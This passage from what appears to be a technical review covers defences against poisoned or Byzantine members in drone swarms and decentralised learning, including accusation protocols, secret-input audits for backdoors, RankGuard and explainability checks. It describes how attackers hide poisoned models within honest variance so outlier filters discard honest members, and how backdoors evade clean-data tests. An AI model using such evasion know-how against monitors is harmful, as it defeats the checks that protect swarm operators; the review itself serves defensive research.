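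Sensor noise can also mask small falsifications. If a drone's position readings have a typical error of 5 metres, a monitor cannot recognise a false shift of 4 metres from one reading. Averaging 25 independent readings would reduce the typical error to 1 metre, which would expose a constant shift if the monitor knew the true position. Satellite positioning errors tend to drift slowly instead of varying independently, so averaging helps less in practice.

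Attackers can hide by sending models that resemble honest ones. Gregoriadis and colleagues simulated 100 members, 20 of them malicious, that learned from users' clicks how to rank search results. In one attack, the malicious members calculated the spread of the honest models and sent models that stayed within it. On WEB30K, one of four benchmarks, with the cleanest click data, honest members' rankings scored 0.245 out of 1 without a defence. Two outlier filters lowered the score to 0.128 and 0.192, and a third left it almost unchanged at 0.247, even though all three were given the share of attackers. The attack places its models closer to the average than most honest models are, so a filter tends to keep the malicious models and discard honest ones. Against a cruder attack, the same filters raised the score from 0.09 to between 0.33 and 0.37.

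The drone that fails may not be the poisoned one. For example, a false position can make a different drone crash, and even a central monitor would identify the wrong drone if it examined only the wreck. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) argues that each drone can act correctly on what it knows while the team duplicates work, leaves gaps or flies dangerously close together. An attacker needs only small distortions if they arrive when drones are replanning or handing over tasks. This is a position paper without experiments, but the simulated crashes described earlier support this part of its argument.

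### Comparing members with their peers

The oldest way to find a bad robot is to look for one that behaves unlike the others. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) lists methods that compare several neighbours' observations of a robot, compare its behaviour with a simulation, or imitate the immune system. All of them were built to detect faults that arise spontaneously in individual robots and that nobody is trying to hide.

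In *SyncSBC* (2026), robots first agree on a common behaviour, such as spreading out. A robot then raises its estimated likelihood of being abnormal when its view of what the swarm is doing repeatedly disagrees with that of the largest group. In one test, the researchers halted a single robot while the rest dispersed, and its estimate rose over time. In another, two robots ran different controllers from the majority. The method suits a robot with uncompromised software but bad data, whereas a Byzantine robot could choose not to report its result.

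Other methods rely on what neighbours can see. *Bugs with Features* (2025) lets a robot mark a neighbour as faulty if the neighbour appears to move too slowly, so that robots don't wait for others that have stopped. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) trains a neural network to predict how robots normally move as they spread over an area, and flags unlikely movements. The method is a redesign of an earlier version that coped poorly with more advanced antagonists.

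All these methods assume that most robots in view behave normally and that poisoning changes how a robot moves. They would miss a robot that wanders over the tiles like the others but reports 0% white. The review *Resilient robot teams* (2022) notes that cryptographic authentication can reveal tampering even if a robot's behaviour doesn't change. But authentication, like signatures, would miss a spoofed sensor.

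### Accusations and blocklists

Robots can also accuse neighbours whose reports contradict their own observations, but liars can make accusations too. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that if honest robots never accuse one another, at least one robot in every accusation is a liar. Its protocol spreads signed accusations through the swarm. Each robot then picks as many accuser–accused pairs as possible, using no robot twice, and blocks both robots in each chosen pair.

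In an example with seven robots, robots 1 and 6 report false sightings of a target. Robot 0 goes to the place robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses robot 1. Robot 5 does the same with robot 6. Robot 3, which can see the real target, accuses both 1 and 6. The protocol pairs 3 with 6 and 0 with 1, so the swarm ignores observations from all four and still trusts 2, 4 and 5. A detector that watched only movement might have suspected robots 0 and 5, because the false reports had sent them to the wrong place.

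Each pair contains at least one liar, so the swarm can never block more honest robots than liars. A liar that falsely accuses honest robots can get only one of them blocked, and is blocked along with it. Blocked honest robots also keep moving and forwarding messages. However, only robot 3 had seen the real target in the example, so the swarm lost its best source until another trusted robot found the target.

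Once the accusations have spread, the protocol blocks every liar if each group of *k* liars is linked by accusations to at least *k* honest robots. It needs less connectivity than W-MSR, and the designer doesn't have to guess the number of liars in advance. One honest observer is enough to spread new information, whereas W-MSR needs *F* + 1. Wardega and colleagues tested the protocol in simulations with up to hundreds of robots that tracked targets, synchronised clocks or worked out their positions.

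The protocol assumes a fixed membership, identities issued by a central authority and, most importantly, honest robots that never make a false accusation. The detector in the alarm example breaks that last assumption. If its 4.75 false flags became accusations between honest members, they could block up to 9.5 honest members without blocking any liars. The protocol therefore works better for clear contradictions, such as an empty spot where a robot reported a target, than for readings that merely look odd.

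### Auditing a neighbour's model

Testing a neighbour's model on clean data doesn't reveal a backdoor. In *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, accuracy on clean data stayed stable as the researchers made the attack stronger. They therefore had some members audit their neighbours' models with secret test inputs.

The audit has three parts. First, the auditor feeds the model nonsense, such as random words or a checkerboard image, because a clean model should have low confidence in its answer, while a backdoored one may assign high confidence to the attacker's category. Second, the auditor adds a little noise inside the model to see whether the output changes sharply. Third, it runs clean examples to check whether a few internal units respond far more strongly than the rest. The auditor then compares each neighbour's results with the median and lowers its trust in any neighbour whose results stand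 out.

In the tests, four of 20 members were auditors. The other members gave the auditors most of the weight they assigned to neighbours. The table shows results for a model that sorted medical text into five categories when 30% of members were malicious. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Defence | Accuracy, network with hubs | Backdoor success, network with hubs | Accuracy, equal links | Backdoor success, equal links |
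|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.1% | 59.4% | 70.3% | 75.4% |
| Dropping extreme values | 71.5% | 46.1% | 72.2% | 40.3% |
| FLAME, which filters by clustering updates | 62.1% | 12.1% | 62.3% | 7.1% |
| Audits, auditors at random | 69.1% | 28.8% | 70.1% | 26.9% |
| Audits, auditors in chosen positions | 70.7% | 9.9% | 68.8% | 19.3% |

The strict filter, FLAME, suppressed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by eight or nine points, probably because it also discarded useful honest updates. Audits reduced accuracy much less, but with equal links the backdoor's success rate was more than twice as high as under FLAME. On traffic signs, audits did better than FLAME on both measures. In the network with hubs, they reduced the backdoor's success rate from 59.9% to 4.1% and kept accuracy at 85%, compared with 73.7% for FLAME.

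The method assumes that the auditors are honest, that fewer than half of each auditor's neighbours are malicious, and that every member that isn't an auditor has one as a neighbour. Someone also has to choose the auditors, and a moving swarm can't keep them in good positions for long. The attackers in these tests disguised their models' parameters but didn't train the models to pass the audit. The paper argues that secret inputs make such training impractical, but that claim still needs testing.

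### Testing a model against one's own record

In RankGuard, the defence that Gregoriadis and colleagues propose for search ranking, each member keeps a private record of its user's searches and clicks. It checks whether an incoming model explains those clicks better than its own model does, rather than whether the incoming model resembles its peers. The check corrects for people's habit of clicking whatever is at the top.

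For each of *n* past searches, the member subtracts its own model's score from the incoming model's. If the differences have mean $\bar X$ and standard deviation *s*, the incoming model gets the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4t}}, \qquad t = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\bar X}{s}.$$

Suppose the incoming model is worse by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After four searches, *t* is −0.4 and the model still gets 17% of the weight. After 100 searches, *t* is −2 and its weight falls to 0.03%. In a test with a mildly poisoned model, about 40 searches were enough to reject it almost completely.

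Against the attack that hid within the honest spread, RankGuard scored 0.391. Members that trained alone scored 0.326, so cooperating still helped. Gregoriadis and colleagues then gave attackers full knowledge of a victim's model and record, and these attackers made members do worse than if they had trained alone. The researchers then tested each model on a random fifth of the record so that the attacker couldn't predict the result. This raised the score from 0.28 to above 0.4, but only after each member had a history of roughly 80 to 150 searches.

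RankGuard also did worse than the outlier filters on another benchmark with noisy clicks, scoring 0.303 against a crude attack while the filters scored about 0.42. The tests covered only attacks that make rankings worse in general. A backdoor that left past searches unaffected would presumably pass undetected.

For a drone, the equivalent record would be its own sightings and what they turned out to be. The test would then be only as reliable as the drone's sensors. If false signals had corrupted the record, the drone would prefer models that agreed with the false data and reject good ones.

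### Explaining a drone's decisions

Explainability methods estimate which parts of an input led to a model's output, so an unusual pattern in these estimates may reveal poisoning. Ottun, Akintola and colleagues tried this for drones that recognise litter in *AI Robustness against Attacks in City-Scale Autonomous Drone Deployments* (2024). Ottun's *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight* (2025) gives a fuller account. The main test used 2,527 litter photographs. The researchers poisoned between 10% and 40% of the data by blurring images or hiding extra data in them.

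The clean model was right 70% of the time. Accuracy fell to 52% when 10% or 20% of the images contained hidden data, but was back up to 67% when 40% did. Ottun suggests that the poisoned pattern begins to dominate what the model learns. An alarm based on accuracy could therefore miss the heaviest poisoning.

The researchers compared SHAP with two other methods, LIME and occlusion sensitivity. All three alter an input and observe how the prediction changes. The researchers measured how much the importance of poisoned pixels varied, and treated a higher value as better identification of poison. For blurring, the averages were 0.35 for LIME, 0.30 for occlusion and 0.17 for SHAP. For hidden data, they were 0.22, 0.26 and 0.10, in the same order. Ottun writes that the values were larger for hidden data, but the averages were larger for blurring. The averages come from ten test images per category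 and are not detection or false-alarm rates, so they don't measure how many honest drones such a check would flag.

Ottun accepts that these methods need prior knowledge of the likely attacks and that their processing drains a drone's battery faster. PADEX, the diagnostic method of Asadi and colleagues, also needs a clean model for comparison. The litter experiment involved one model at a time, so it provides no evidence about poison that spreads between drones.

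Ottun's thesis proposes AntiVenom, which monitors processor speed, memory use and temperature while a device trains. In a preliminary test, a small computer ran hotter and trained for longer as the poisoned share of its data rose from 5% to 20%. This monitoring needs no access to the model, but it has to correct for differences in how computers react to the same load. Honest data from unfamiliar surroundings might also raise a false alarm by making training harder.

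### Cross-checks and local containment

The combined judgement of a swarm's many observers can be far better than any one member's. Suppose five neighbours judge each member independently, with the error rates from the alarm example, and the swarm excludes a member only if at least three flag it. On average, the swarm would exclude 4.96 of the five poisoned members and 0.11 honest ones.

The improvement depends on honest, independent judges. If two of the five lie and always accuse, an honest member is excluded whenever at least one of the other three makes a mistake, which has a probability of 14%. Five drones with the same flawed software may also all make the same mistake. Checks that use different kinds of evidence, such as a camera image and a radio measurement of distance, are more likely to fail separately. A central monitor could pool the same observations, but a swarm can act on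 them even without a link to a controller.

Members can also ignore a suspect's data without expelling it from the swarm. With six neighbours and a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest member would wrongly ignore about 0.3 neighbours on average, and other members could still use those neighbours' data. This is a much smaller loss than expelling five honest members from the whole swarm. But ignoring a suspect doesn't remove the data it has already passed on, and a suspect that moves can send data to new neighbours.

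*Beyond Passive Aggregation* shows mathematically that strict filters tend to cut links to honest members as well as dishonest ones, which makes the network easier to split and slows agreement. Its auditors therefore return to neglected neighbours from time to time, so that no exclusion is permanent. Losing information may matter more than losing links. If only one drone has flown over a polluted corner of a lake, its readings will look wrong to all the others, and excluding it removes the data the swarm was sent to find. Giving a suspect less weight or sending another drone to look is usually a better first response than exclusion.

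### Rules for the whole group

Imani and Lan propose checking conditions that the whole team must always meet, instead of certifying each drone separately. For example, if 20 drones can each search at most one strip of a field per minute, they can search at most 200 strips in ten minutes. If their shared map shows 230 strips searched by then, at least 30 entries are false, even if each looks plausible alone. Other conditions could require a minimum distance between drones or exactly one drone for each task.

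Such rules don't require a correct answer for every drone, and they can catch harm that appears far from the poisoned member. But they would miss false reports that kept the total below 200, and they would miss a formation drifting as one rigid body, because the distances between its drones don't change. Pairs of drones can check their separation with their own sensors, but checking a total requires a common map or a count passed from member to member, which false reports can corrupt. A ground station could do the counting without giving orders, so the drones' decisions would stay decentralised, but this would require a working link and a monitor that the attacker hasn't captured.

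A broken rule also doesn't show which member sent false data. The swarm can respond without deciding whom to expel, by slowing down, spreading out or searching the doubtful strips again. A false alarm then delays the work but doesn't remove an honest member. An attacker who learned the rules could still trigger these responses on purpose and keep the swarm from finishing its work.
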